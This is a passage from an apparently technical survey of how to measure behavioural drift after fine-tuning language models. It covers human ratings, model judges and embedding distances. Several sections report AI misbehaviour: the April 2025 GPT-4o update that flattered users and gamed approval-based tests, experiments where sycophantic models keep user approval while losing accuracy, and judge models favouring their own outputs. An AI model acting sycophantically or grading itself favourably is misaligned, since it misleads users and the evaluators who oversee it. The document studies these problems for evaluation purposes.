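Qiu and colleagues' study used 90 pairs of answers to open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. The pairs covered a wide range of embedding similarity, and the researchers edited some of them to vary headings, bullet points and stock openings and closings without changing the content. Eight annotators rated the pairs, with three annotators per pair. On the first day, they rated overall similarity from 1 to 5. The next day, without advance notice, they rated the same pairs again, once for meaning and once for form.

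Both meaning and form contributed to the overall ratings. The rank correlation with overall similarity was 0.714 for meaning, after controlling for form, and 0.326 for form, after controlling for meaning. Two answers with the same meaning therefore seem more alike if they also look alike. The researchers also gave both answers in each of three dissimilar pairs the same kinds of formatting. Annotators rated these pairs lower on meaning than ordinary dissimilar pairs, but no lower overall. This also suggests that form affects overall ratings, though three pairs are weak evidence.

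Whole-response embedding similarity, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two complete answers, correlated only 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. A sentence-level measure reached 0.606. It matches each sentence to the most similar sentence in the other answer, averages these similarities in each direction, and combines the two averages. Both measures use the same encoder, so the improvement seems to come from comparing smaller pieces of text, though Qiu and colleagues claim only that 0.606 is numerically higher. Whole-response similarity had a correlation of 0.140 with form, which is not statistically significant. Whether both answers used lists correlated much more strongly with form, at 0.590.

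The human ratings are noisy too. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between annotators and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.606 for form but only 0.329 for meaning. Annotators were more consistent with themselves, with scores moving by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average when they unknowingly rated a pair a second time. A small drop in average similarity after fine-tuning could therefore come from a change of annotators.

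To put measures with different units on one scale, Qiu and colleagues define a normalized similarity:

$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}$$

$D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between two answers to the same prompt from one model, $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the average when the two answers come from different models, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average for random pairs drawn from all prompts and models. $N$ is 1 if answers from different models differ no more than answers from the same model, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs. Across 18 models, the embedding distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 at random, so $N = (0.895 - 0.176)/(0.895 - 0.101) \approx 0.91$. For stock openings such as "Great question!", $N$ was about 0.11, which means that on this measure the models differed almost as much as random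 pairs.

The formula would work equally well for a reference model and its fine-tuned version, with $D_{\text{intra}}$ as the noise floor. But $N$ also falls when models merely become more repetitive, because $D_{\text{intra}}$ shrinks. Qiu and colleagues therefore report the distances separately when they track models during training.

They followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Many of the conventions that distinguish the two became pronounced during SFT. DPO then brought their content closer together. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, and the sentence-level measure and word overlap showed the same trend. In form, the models differed more in their use of headings and in their stock openings and closings by the end of RLVR, but less in how densely they used lists. The gap in variety of vocabulary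 widened during DPO and narrowed during RLVR. These distances compare the two models at the same stage, so they don't show how far DPO moved either model from its own SFT version. They also don't measure which position an answer takes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Similarity ratings are rare in practice, whereas developers collect preferences constantly. Preferences played a large part in the release of the flattering GPT-4o update. According to OpenAI's account, its offline evaluations, which run on fixed datasets, covered math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and how they used it. Experienced model designers also talked to the new version, in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The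 evaluations and the A/B test looked good. The designers had not been explicitly asked to look for sycophancy, and only some of them had misgivings.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The update's numbers were good, but there was also a vague unease about it. The company released it because of the positive signals from users and later called that decision "the wrong call".

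The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

How OpenAI trained the update helps explain why the user test was a poor safeguard. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings encourages it, and the flattery then makes the model look better in a test based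 on such ratings.

User feedback still has some value, since it helped expose the problem over the weekend. But a developer can't tell from a rise in approval alone whether the model became more useful or more flattering. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good.

### Approval and accuracy in experiments

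The GPT-4o episode is a single case, reported by the company responsible, but experiments have found the same weakness. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used system prompts to create an "objective" version and two sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and compared them with a default version that had no such prompt. They measured how often each version answered truthfully while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. They also had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 use one for feedback on their writing.

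| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Agreement with users' stated views | Ratings from participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 54.8% | Less respectful and satisfying than the others |
| Default | 59.6% | 71.7% | No significant difference from the sycophantic versions |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 89.5% | No significant difference from the default |

If a developer had trained the default version into the strongly sycophantic one, accuracy under pressure would have collapsed while user ratings showed no clear change. Training the objective version into the default would have lowered accuracy by 22 points and raised ratings. However, each study had only about 50 people per version, so moderate differences in ratings could go undetected. The participants also discussed opinions or wrote emails, so they may seldom have seen the factual failures that the benchmark measured.

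In other studies, people preferred the sycophantic version. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated the quality of sycophantic responses about 9% higher, both in hypothetical cases and in live conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen assistant had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

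People can recognize sycophancy when asked about it. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) describes an experiment with responses to conflicts at work and in private life, written at five levels from critical to extremely sycophantic. Perceived sycophancy rose with the intended level, but quality ratings rose only up to the neutral or mildly affirming responses and fell for the sycophantic ones. A critical answer and a fawning one can therefore get similar quality ratings even though readers can easily tell them apart, so a tester worried about flattery should ask raters about it directly.

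Preferences can be just as uninformative about other values. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) examines which traits win votes in several collections of human feedback. In data from arenas, where visitors vote between two models' answers, visitors showed roughly no preference for responses that were less harmful or that raised ethical considerations. A fine-tuned model could stop raising such considerations and keep its win rate.

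### How much people can read

A good question doesn't help if the behavior is missing from the responses that people read. Qiu and colleagues' annotators each spent an hour judging about 41 pairs twice, once in each round, or roughly 43 seconds per judgment. As the previous section showed, a tester needs about 30,000 responses to be 95% sure of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 10,000. At the same pace, one person would need about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, to read them once for each version of the model. A second opinion on each response would double that.

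### Three ways to prompt a model judge

Most large comparisons use a model judge because it can read 30,000 responses in an afternoon. With a rubric, the judge uses a written list of criteria to decide whether a response meets each one, or to score the response. In a pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses. With an open-ended prompt, it reads responses from both versions and describes what differs.

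Open-ended prompts are the most interesting for measuring drift, because the tester doesn't have to know what to look for. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) give both versions of a model the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model lists the differences between the two responses to each prompt, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives more harmful advice". A judge then tests the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. It records how often the stated behavior appears and, when it does, how often it comes from the model named in the hypothesis.

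Kempf and colleagues tried the method on a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. It found that the model now gave unethical or dangerous advice. This behavior appeared in only 3.4% of the new response pairs, but always in the fine-tuned model's response. The method also found that the average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. When they instead looked for the tokens where the KL divergence between two models' predictions was highest, they mainly found differences in formatting.

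The method failed on a version of Gemma 2 trained to assume its user was a woman. It correctly reported that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed, but it missed the assumption. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit the assumption, and none of the responses stated it.

A language model asked to name a difference between two sets of text will usually find one, so its hypotheses need a strict test. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that sees a hypothesis and one new response, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores how well the response fits each model's supposed behavior. A hypothesis is kept only if these scores differ significantly between the two models after a correction for testing many hypotheses. To check the method, Pope and colleagues used prompts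 to give a Gemini model 36 different personas. The method identified the persona in every run, even when the questions were about other subjects.

The number of hypotheses that survive the blind test also roughly indicates how much a model's behavior changed. Pope and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning, and on average 108 of 135 hypotheses survived. When they studied a much narrower change, an edit to a model's factual knowledge, 41 of 135 survived.

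### Biases that can look like drift

The order in which a judge sees two answers can matter more than their content. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had open models from four families compare answers in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the order was swapped. Chance alone can't explain this. If a judge picks the better answer with probability $p$ each time, two independent verdicts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. The judges chose the answer shown first 77.8% of the time. A tester who always showed the fine-tuned model's answer first could therefore find a large improvement even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

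More capable judges are less biased, but they still show some bias. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the answers, compared with 32.0% for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The bias caused by a fixed string of harmless padding was 54.7% for the small model and about 13% for the MiniMax models. The usual remedy for position bias is to run both orders and count a reversal as a tie, but Awuni and colleagues point out that this also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

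Model judges also favor answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Gemma's answers won 54.3% of comparisons when another Gemma model was the judge and 45.9% when models from the other three families judged them. The advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across the four families, and human ratings of quality didn't account for it. Familiarity may explain much of it. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own family, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. If familiarity is the cause, fine-tuning a model on text written by the judge's family could raise its score even if its answers got no better.

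A detailed rubric doesn't remove a judge's bias toward its own responses. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can verify. When a response failed a criterion, judges could be over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own medical answers higher than other judges did, by 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without one.

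Finally, the judge may change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three judges score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient, while the newer Gemma judge was stricter on constructed test cases and less clearly so on the proposals. The newer Mistral judge was slightly more lenient on average, but 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were not in the older version's top 30%. Someone who scored the reference model with the older version of a judge and the fine-tuned model with the newer one would mistake these shifts for drift. Rescoring both sets of responses with one fixed judge avoids the problem.

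### When several judges agree

Testers often use several judges and trust a verdict if most of them agree. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in 57 runs by a coding agent, ten of which had succeeded. The two judges from the GPT-6 generation marked the same step in 52 runs. GPT-5.5 and the older o3, which agreed more often than any other pair from different lineages, marked the same step in 21, and judges from all three lineages agreed in only 3.

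The close agreement between the GPT-6 judges mostly reflected a shared way of reading the runs rather than accuracy. Shen and colleagues checked the marked steps by restarting the agent many times from just before and just after them. At 30 of the 46 steps that each GPT-6 judge had marked in failed runs, the agent's chance of success hadn't fallen at all. Both judges also found a "mistake" in eight of the ten successful runs.

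Judges from different companies can share errors as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges' choices with trusted labels and calculated how strongly their errors correlate. For $n$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

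Their ten judges, five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.206 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that nine judges were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.4 independent ones.

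Shared lineage is therefore a reason to suspect that judges will make correlated errors, but this can also happen with judges from different lineages. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated about as strongly between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, using the majority of five votes from Qwen3-1.7B instead of a single vote raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

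Combining frontier judges with weaker open ones gave Hossain and colleagues the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9, but the mixed group wasn't always the most accurate. On general questions, it was right 91.5% of the time, while a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, the mixed group was right 71.3% of the time. The same three frontier judges were right 71% of the time on average when judging individually, and 68% of the time by majority vote.

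## Change measured with text embeddings of the responses

A judge's verdict can depend on the question it is asked, the order of the answers and the family of the model that wrote them. An encoder processes each response separately and always gives the same text the same vector, so the tester doesn't have to phrase a question or balance the order of the answers. The tester then measures the distance between the vectors from the two versions of the model.

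### From prompts to clouds of vectors

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the prompt set, for example 200 questions of the kind that users ask.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from both versions, with the same settings. Ten per prompt makes 4,000 responses in total.
3. Run every response through one encoder. Each response becomes a point in a space with, say, 768 dimensions.
4. For each prompt, compare the cloud of points from the reference model with the cloud from the fine-tuned model, and average the results over the prompts.

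The last step should keep the prompts separate. Embeddings of answers about mortgages lie far from embeddings of answers about measles even if one model wrote both, and if the prompts were pooled, these differences would obscure the effect of fine-tuning.

Testers like this space because the procedure needs only text. It works on a hosted model whose weights and probabilities are secret, and on two models with different tokenizers, which token-by-token KL can't handle. Testers also don't have to list the behaviors of interest in advance. Embedding is cheap too. At the January 2025 prices that *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) lists for three commercial encoders, embedding 100 million tokens cost between $2 and $13. The drawback is that the encoder's training determines which texts count as similar, so another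 encoder can give another result.

### Three ways to compare two clouds

The simplest way to compare two sets of response embeddings is to average each set and measure the distance between the averages. This ignores how the embeddings in each set spread around their average.

The energy distance uses the whole cloud. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the vectors of two responses from the reference model, and $v$ and $v'$ those of two responses from the fine-tuned one:

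$$E=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert u-v\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert u-u'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert v-v'\rVert$$

Like the related MMD, energy distance compares how far apart responses are across the two versions with how far apart they are within each. Under mild conditions, it is zero only if the two sets of embeddings have the same distribution. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, prefer it to MMD partly because it has no parameters to set. It doesn't show the direction of the change, since it is a single number that can't be negative except through sampling error.

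A third option is to pair each response from one version with a response from the other and average the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between their embeddings. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for monitoring models that repeatedly improve themselves, halves this average so that it runs from 0 to 1. Pairing is convenient when there is only one response per version, but it mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the model's ordinary randomness.

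A made-up encoder with two dimensions shows the difference. Suppose the models are asked whether to ban cars from the city center. The first number in each embedding is the same for every answer on this subject, and the second is the answer's stance, positive if it supports the ban. The reference model is nearly neutral, with half its answers at (1, 0.1) and half at (1, −0.1). A polarized fine-tune has half its answers at (1, 1) and half at (1, −1). A one-sided fine-tune always supports the ban, with half at (1, 1.1) and half at (1, 0.9).

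The reference model's answers and the polarized fine-tune's answers both average (1, 0), so the distance between the means is zero. A reference answer is either 0.9 or 1.1 away from a polarized one, which averages to 1.0. Two reference answers are 0.1 apart on average, and two polarized answers are 1.0 apart on average. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 1.0 − 0.1 − 1.0 = 0.9.

| Comparison | Distance between means | Energy distance | Average paired cosine distance |
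|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with itself | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Reference with polarized | 0 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Reference with one-sided | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.30 |
| Polarized with itself | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The paired distance detects the polarized fine-tune, but its value, 0.30, is the same as for the one-sided fine-tune. It is also larger between the polarized model and itself than between the polarized model and the reference model. Only the energy distance detects the split, distinguishes it from the one-sided shift, and stays at zero when nothing has changed.

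Many encoders scale every vector to length 1, which makes the mean slightly more sensitive to a split between opposed answers. The average of two opposed answers then lies inside the unit sphere, while a neutral answer lies on its surface. If each opposed answer is 0.5 away from the neutral one, a change from all neutral answers to an even split moves the mean by 0.125, compared with 0.5 if all answers shift to one side.

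The choice of distance inside the energy formula matters for the same reason. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) measures how much each word of a prompt affects the output, and computes an energy distance from 40 responses per prompt using cosine distance. With cosine distance, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the averages of the length-1 vectors. It therefore compares only means, so a tester who wants to detect polarization should use straight-line distance instead.

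### Preference training and human answers

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the energy distance to study how DPO changes a model's responses in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* They took questions from Reddit and StackExchange that several people had answered, and measured how far the responses of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were from the human answers to the same questions. They then ran DPO on pairs of human answers and measured the distance again.

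DPO moved the models away from the human answers in all four combinations of model and dataset, by 0.033 to 0.097, when they had first been trained to imitate those answers. When DPO started from the unchanged models, it moved them closer in three combinations, by 0.028 to 0.047, and away in one, by 0.016. To estimate the noise, a single model's responses were split at random and the halves compared, which gave differences between −0.009 and +0.015. The 0.016 increase in distance is therefore hard to distinguish from noise, but most of the other changes are clearly larger than the noise.

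An energy distance can grow because the model's responses move away from the human ones or because they become more like one another, which shrinks one of the terms that the formula subtracts. Yuan and colleagues report the two parts separately, and others who measure drift this way could too. Measuring from human answers also shows whether the model moved toward them or away from them. But two versions of the model can be equally far from the human answers and still be far from each other, so this distance doesn't measure total drift. A move away from human answers also isn't necessarily bad, since people can be rude or wrong.

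### The data kernel perspective space

With many fine-tuned models, a table of distances is hard to read. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, turn it into a map. Every model $i$ answers the same $m$ prompts, $r$ times each. They average the $r$ vectors for each prompt and stack the $m$ averages as the rows of a matrix $\bar X_i$. The distance between models $i$ and $i'$ is

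$$D_{ii'}=\frac1m\lVert\bar X_i-\bar X_{i'}\rVert_F$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Here it combines the per-prompt distances between the two models' averages. If the averages are 0.2 apart on each of 100 prompts, the norm is 2 and $D$ is 0.02.

With 400 prompts and the same gap of 0.2, $D$ would be 0.01. Every distance shrinks toward zero as prompts are added, so published values are comparable only if they use the same number of prompts. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2026) divides by $\sqrt m$ instead, which gives 0.2 in both cases.

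Multidimensional scaling then assigns each model a point in a low-dimensional space, so that the distances between points match those in the table as closely as possible. This space is called the data kernel perspective space, or DKPS. It can show which of 50 fine-tunes moved in the same direction from the reference model, but with only one fine-tune it adds nothing to the distance already in the table.

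Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024) prove in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* that the map is consistent. As the number of responses per prompt grows, the distances on the estimated map approach those on the map that unlimited sampling would give. This remains true as the number of prompts and models grows, as long as the average variance of the responses grows more slowly than $r$. Helm and colleagues extend the result to prediction, showing that a classifier trained on the estimated points will eventually do as well as one trained on the exact points.

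These theorems cover only sampling error. Even the exact points reflect only what the encoder captures from the responses, and Helm and colleagues state that their results don't show how much information about the models is lost in producing those points. The map also uses only averages, so it can't show the polarized fine-tune in the example. Different prompts produce different maps, and there is no way to know in advance which prompts are best for a given purpose.

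### Relevant and unrelated prompts

Helm and colleagues show how much the prompts matter in an experiment with 50 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B Chat. They trained each version with LoRA on 500 questions and answers from Yahoo Answers. For 25 versions, the data covered only six topics, such as health and sports. The other 25 also received some data on politics and government, which stood in for sensitive information that a model should not have seen. The task was to use the models' responses to distinguish the two groups.

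With ten prompts about politics, the two groups separated on the map, and models trained on more political data generally lay farther from the boundary. The rank correlation between a model's position and its amount of political data was 0.42. With ten prompts on topics that appeared in none of the training data, the groups were hard to separate and the correlation was 0.08, which could easily be chance. It took about 50 unrelated prompts to classify the models as well as ten relevant ones did.

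Fine-tuning on politics slightly changes a model's answers about other subjects, so unrelated prompts can help reveal the fine-tuning if there are enough of them. But a tester who doesn't know what a model was fine-tuned on will mostly choose unrelated prompts, and may then report a small change in a model that has changed a great deal on one subject. The experiment also identifies only what a model was trained on, and doesn't show that any model's political views changed.

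Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, work out how many prompts are enough. In the simplest case, the models differ along one direction, and a share $\rho$ of the available prompts is uninformative about that direction. The chance that $m$ randomly chosen prompts are all uninformative is then $\rho^m$. If nine in ten prompts are uninformative, it takes 29 prompts to bring this chance below 5%.

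They also describe a way to find informative prompts without reading them. For every prompt, they compute the distance between each pair of models. A singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main pattern in a table, then gives each prompt a weight, and prompts with high weights separate the models best. One test used 100 copies of a Mistral model with different system prompts. Half of the system prompts included a subtle, value-relevant change, a sentence telling the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. Prompts picked by weight detected this change with fewer errors than random prompts did, although the weights agreed only loosely with the researchers' own division of the prompts into requests for recommendations and factual questions.

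Their method replaces the distance between means with the energy distance. In the experiments, however, every model answered at temperature zero, so each cloud was a single point, and the energy distance between two clouds was twice the distance between their points. The experiments therefore don't test whether comparing whole clouds helps. The 2024 experiments also used one response per prompt.

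### Predicting how safe a model is

The adapters differed in their training data. Helm and colleagues also tested whether the map contains information about behavior, using 58 public models that included base models, fine-tunes and merges of several models. One classifier scored each model's responses for toxicity, and another scored them for bias against social groups. The researchers hid one model's score at a time and predicted it from the nearest model on the map.

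With enough prompts, this prediction was more accurate than the average score of all the models. It was also more accurate than the average score of the model's known relatives, meaning the models it came from or that came from it. The second comparison is stronger evidence, because a map that only captured which models are related would predict no better than the relatives' average. So the embeddings carry some information about toxicity and bias. The prompts were relevant in the sense of the previous experiment, though, because they came from collections designed to provoke toxic or biased text.

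Later work uses the same idea to predict benchmark scores. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) predicts a new model's score from a few of its responses and the saved responses of older models. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that all models answer the same prompts. It compares responses to similar prompts and gives more weight to pairs whose prompts are closest. This could help a tester who has only old transcripts from a reference model that is no longer available.

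On a suite of 18 tasks, with one response per task, predictions from embeddings missed the true score by 0.137 on average, while grading the response directly missed it by 0.292. With eight responses per task, grading had the smaller error, 0.092 against 0.109. On a second suite, the embedding predictions were still more accurate at eight responses. If a tester knows what to score and can collect more than a handful of responses, embeddings may not be worth using.

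### How many responses are enough

Averages of a few responses are noisy, and the noise always makes two models look farther apart. Let $\mu$ be a model's exact average vector for a prompt and $\gamma$ the average squared distance of its responses from $\mu$. With $r$ responses from each version,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\bar u-\bar v\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_{\text{ref}}-\mu_{\text{new}}\rVert^2+\frac{\gamma_{\text{ref}}+\gamma_{\text{new}}}{r}$$

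The last term is a noise floor. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 for both versions and $r$ is 5 responses per prompt, two sets of responses from the same model will appear about 0.2 apart. With 20 responses per prompt, the floor falls to 0.1. Adding prompts makes the estimate steadier but doesn't lower the floor, so the tester has to subtract it or measure it by comparing the reference model with itself.

Acharyya and colleagues derive a limit on the error of the whole map. For $n$ models, the error is with high probability at most a constant times

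$$a\,\frac{n}{\sqrt{mr}}+\frac{\Gamma}{r}$$

where $a$ collects several other constants and $\Gamma$ is an upper limit on $\gamma$. If the number of prompts is fixed, $r$ has to grow faster than $n^2$ for the guarantee to hold, so twice as many models need more than four times as many responses per prompt. The limit also yields a simple test. If every point on the map is within a distance $\kappa$ of its exact position, two models whose points are more than $2\kappa$ apart must really differ.

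They checked the limit with responses from the small model Gemma-2-2b to two questions. With 8 models and about 300 responses per question, the error was 0.013 and the limit was 0.105. With 20 models and about 3,800 responses, the error was 0.008 and the limit was 0.018. But to compute the limits, they had to choose values for constants that the theorem does not specify, including one they set to 0.0005 in their simulations. The theorem is therefore more useful for estimating how the number of responses should grow than for deciding how many to collect.

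Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues found that adding new prompts seemed to improve the map more than collecting the same number of extra responses to old prompts. The better choice depends on how much the responses vary, and a single response per prompt can't show that a model has become polarized.

### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

A distance alone doesn't show whether it could have arisen by chance. Rauba and colleagues address this with distribution-based perturbation analysis, a hypothesis test that works on one prompt at a time. They designed it mainly to study the effects of changing a prompt, but it can also compare two models on the same prompt.

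1. Sample $k$ responses from each version.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every two reference responses. These values form the null distribution, which shows how similar two responses are when nothing has changed. Then compute the similarity between every reference response and every response from the fine-tuned model. With 20 responses from each version, there are 190 values in the first set and 400 in the second.
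3. Measure how much the two sets of similarities differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that compares each distribution with the average of the two. The result is the effect size.
4. Randomly divide the pooled responses between the two versions many times, as in the test of tool choices. The p-value is the share of these random divisions with an effect at least as large as the real one, after adding 1 to both counts. If 9 of 999 random divisions reach it, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01.

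In one experiment, GPT-4 answered a health question with and without an instruction to play a role. The effect size was 0.32 for a comedian, which was highly significant, and 0.22 for a doctor, which was not significant. An effect size of about 0.2 can therefore occur when the test finds no significant change, so it isn't evidence of a moderate change.

They also compared several models with GPT-4, and only Llama 3.1 and the tiny SmolLM gave significantly different responses. The others probably didn't all answer just like GPT-4. A nonsignificant result means only that the test detected no shift in the similarity scores with that many samples, and Rauba and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that two distributions are identical.

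The choice of distance affects what the test can detect. When the role experiment was repeated with several distances, the test found significant changes for two of eight roles with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and for all eight with the energy distance. The energy distance was still far higher for the comedian and the child than for the doctor or the nurse, so the size of the effect remained informative even though the change was significant for every role.

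The test can also miss a change because it never compares the fine-tuned model's responses with each other. Suppose the reference model argues for the car ban half the time and against it half the time, always using the same words for each side, and the fine-tuned model gives only the argument in favor, in those same words. Two reference responses match half the time, and so do a reference response and a fine-tuned one. The two sets of similarities are practically the same, so the effect size is close to zero even though the fine-tuned model has dropped one side of the argument. Swapping the roles of the two models reveals the change, since the fine-tuned model's responses always match each other. The energy distance detects it in either order.

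A drift report covers many prompts, and running a separate test on each produces false alarms. The standard correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 200 prompts, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00025, and each test needs at least 3,999 random divisions to produce a p-value that low. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by adding up the energy distances over all prompts and testing the total once. Their system checks hosted models at regular intervals with 800 very short requests. In trials, it detected a new model version or a switch to 8-bit weights at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Like the log-probability test of Chauvin and colleagues, it doesn't distinguish such changes from fine-tuning.

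## How text embeddings distort the measurement

The distance between embeddings is a useful measure of drift only if the encoder gives different vectors to texts that differ in ways the tester cares about. Rauba and colleagues explicitly assume in their test that if people find two pairs of responses equally similar, the encoder places both pairs equally far apart. Encoders often violate this assumption. Developers train and evaluate them largely on tasks such as search, where a good encoder places a question near texts that discuss its subject, whichever side they take. The resulting errors are systematic, so collecting more responses doesn't remove them.

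### Stance and wording

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tested whether encoders place texts close together when the same person would agree with both. One example is a statement that something "should be legal" because religion has no place in politics. GPT-4o rewrote it twice. One version reversed the opinion by changing only "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The other kept the opinion but reworded it, arguing that legislation must stay free of religious influence. The encoder sentence-T5-XL gave the original statement a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the reversed version and 0.82 with the reworded one.

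Suppose the original statement is the reference model's answer. If a fine-tuned model reversed that position, its answer would be at a cosine distance of 0.13 from the original, while an answer that only rephrased the original would be at 0.18.

To explain this, Blair and colleagues assume that a few directions in the embedding space carry the stance on a given topic. Every embedding then has a part along these directions, $u_S$, and a remainder, $u_N$, which reflects wording, style and subject. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is the sum of a preference part and a nuisance part:

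$$\cos(u,v)=u_S\cdot v_S+u_N\cdot v_N$$

Let $u$ be the original statement, $p$ the match and $q$ the distractor. The encoder ranks the two rewrites correctly if this margin is positive:

$$\cos(u,p)-\cos(u,q)=\underbrace{u_S\cdot(p_S-q_S)}_{\Delta_S}+\underbrace{u_N\cdot(p_N-q_N)}_{\Delta_N}$$

In the example, the margin is −0.05. The preference part might favor the match by 0.10 while the nuisance part favors the distractor by 0.15. Cosine similarity weights both parts equally, so the larger one determines the sign of the margin.

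In ordinary writing the two parts often agree, because people who share an opinion also tend to share vocabulary. On two deliberation platforms, participants' approval rate was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the fifth of statements closest to their own text than for the most distant fifth. Either part could have produced this result. Blair and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o turn real participants' texts into 875 hard triplets like the one above, in which wording and stance conflict. For comparison, they also tested encoders on natural data from 11 collections of votes and ratings, where an encoder is right if it places a participant's text closer to the statement that the participant rated higher. Guessing would score 50% on either test. The last column gives results after the retraining described below.

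| Encoder | Natural data | Hard triplets | Hard triplets after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% | 27.4% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% | 32.8% |

The original BGE encoder placed the opposite opinion closer in almost 94% of the triplets. Blair and colleagues infer that nearly all the apparent preference signal in natural data comes from the nuisance part. But they found that a simple linear map, applied to the unchanged embeddings of sentence-T5-XL, recovers stance quite well, so the vectors contain the stance but cosine similarity gives it too little weight.

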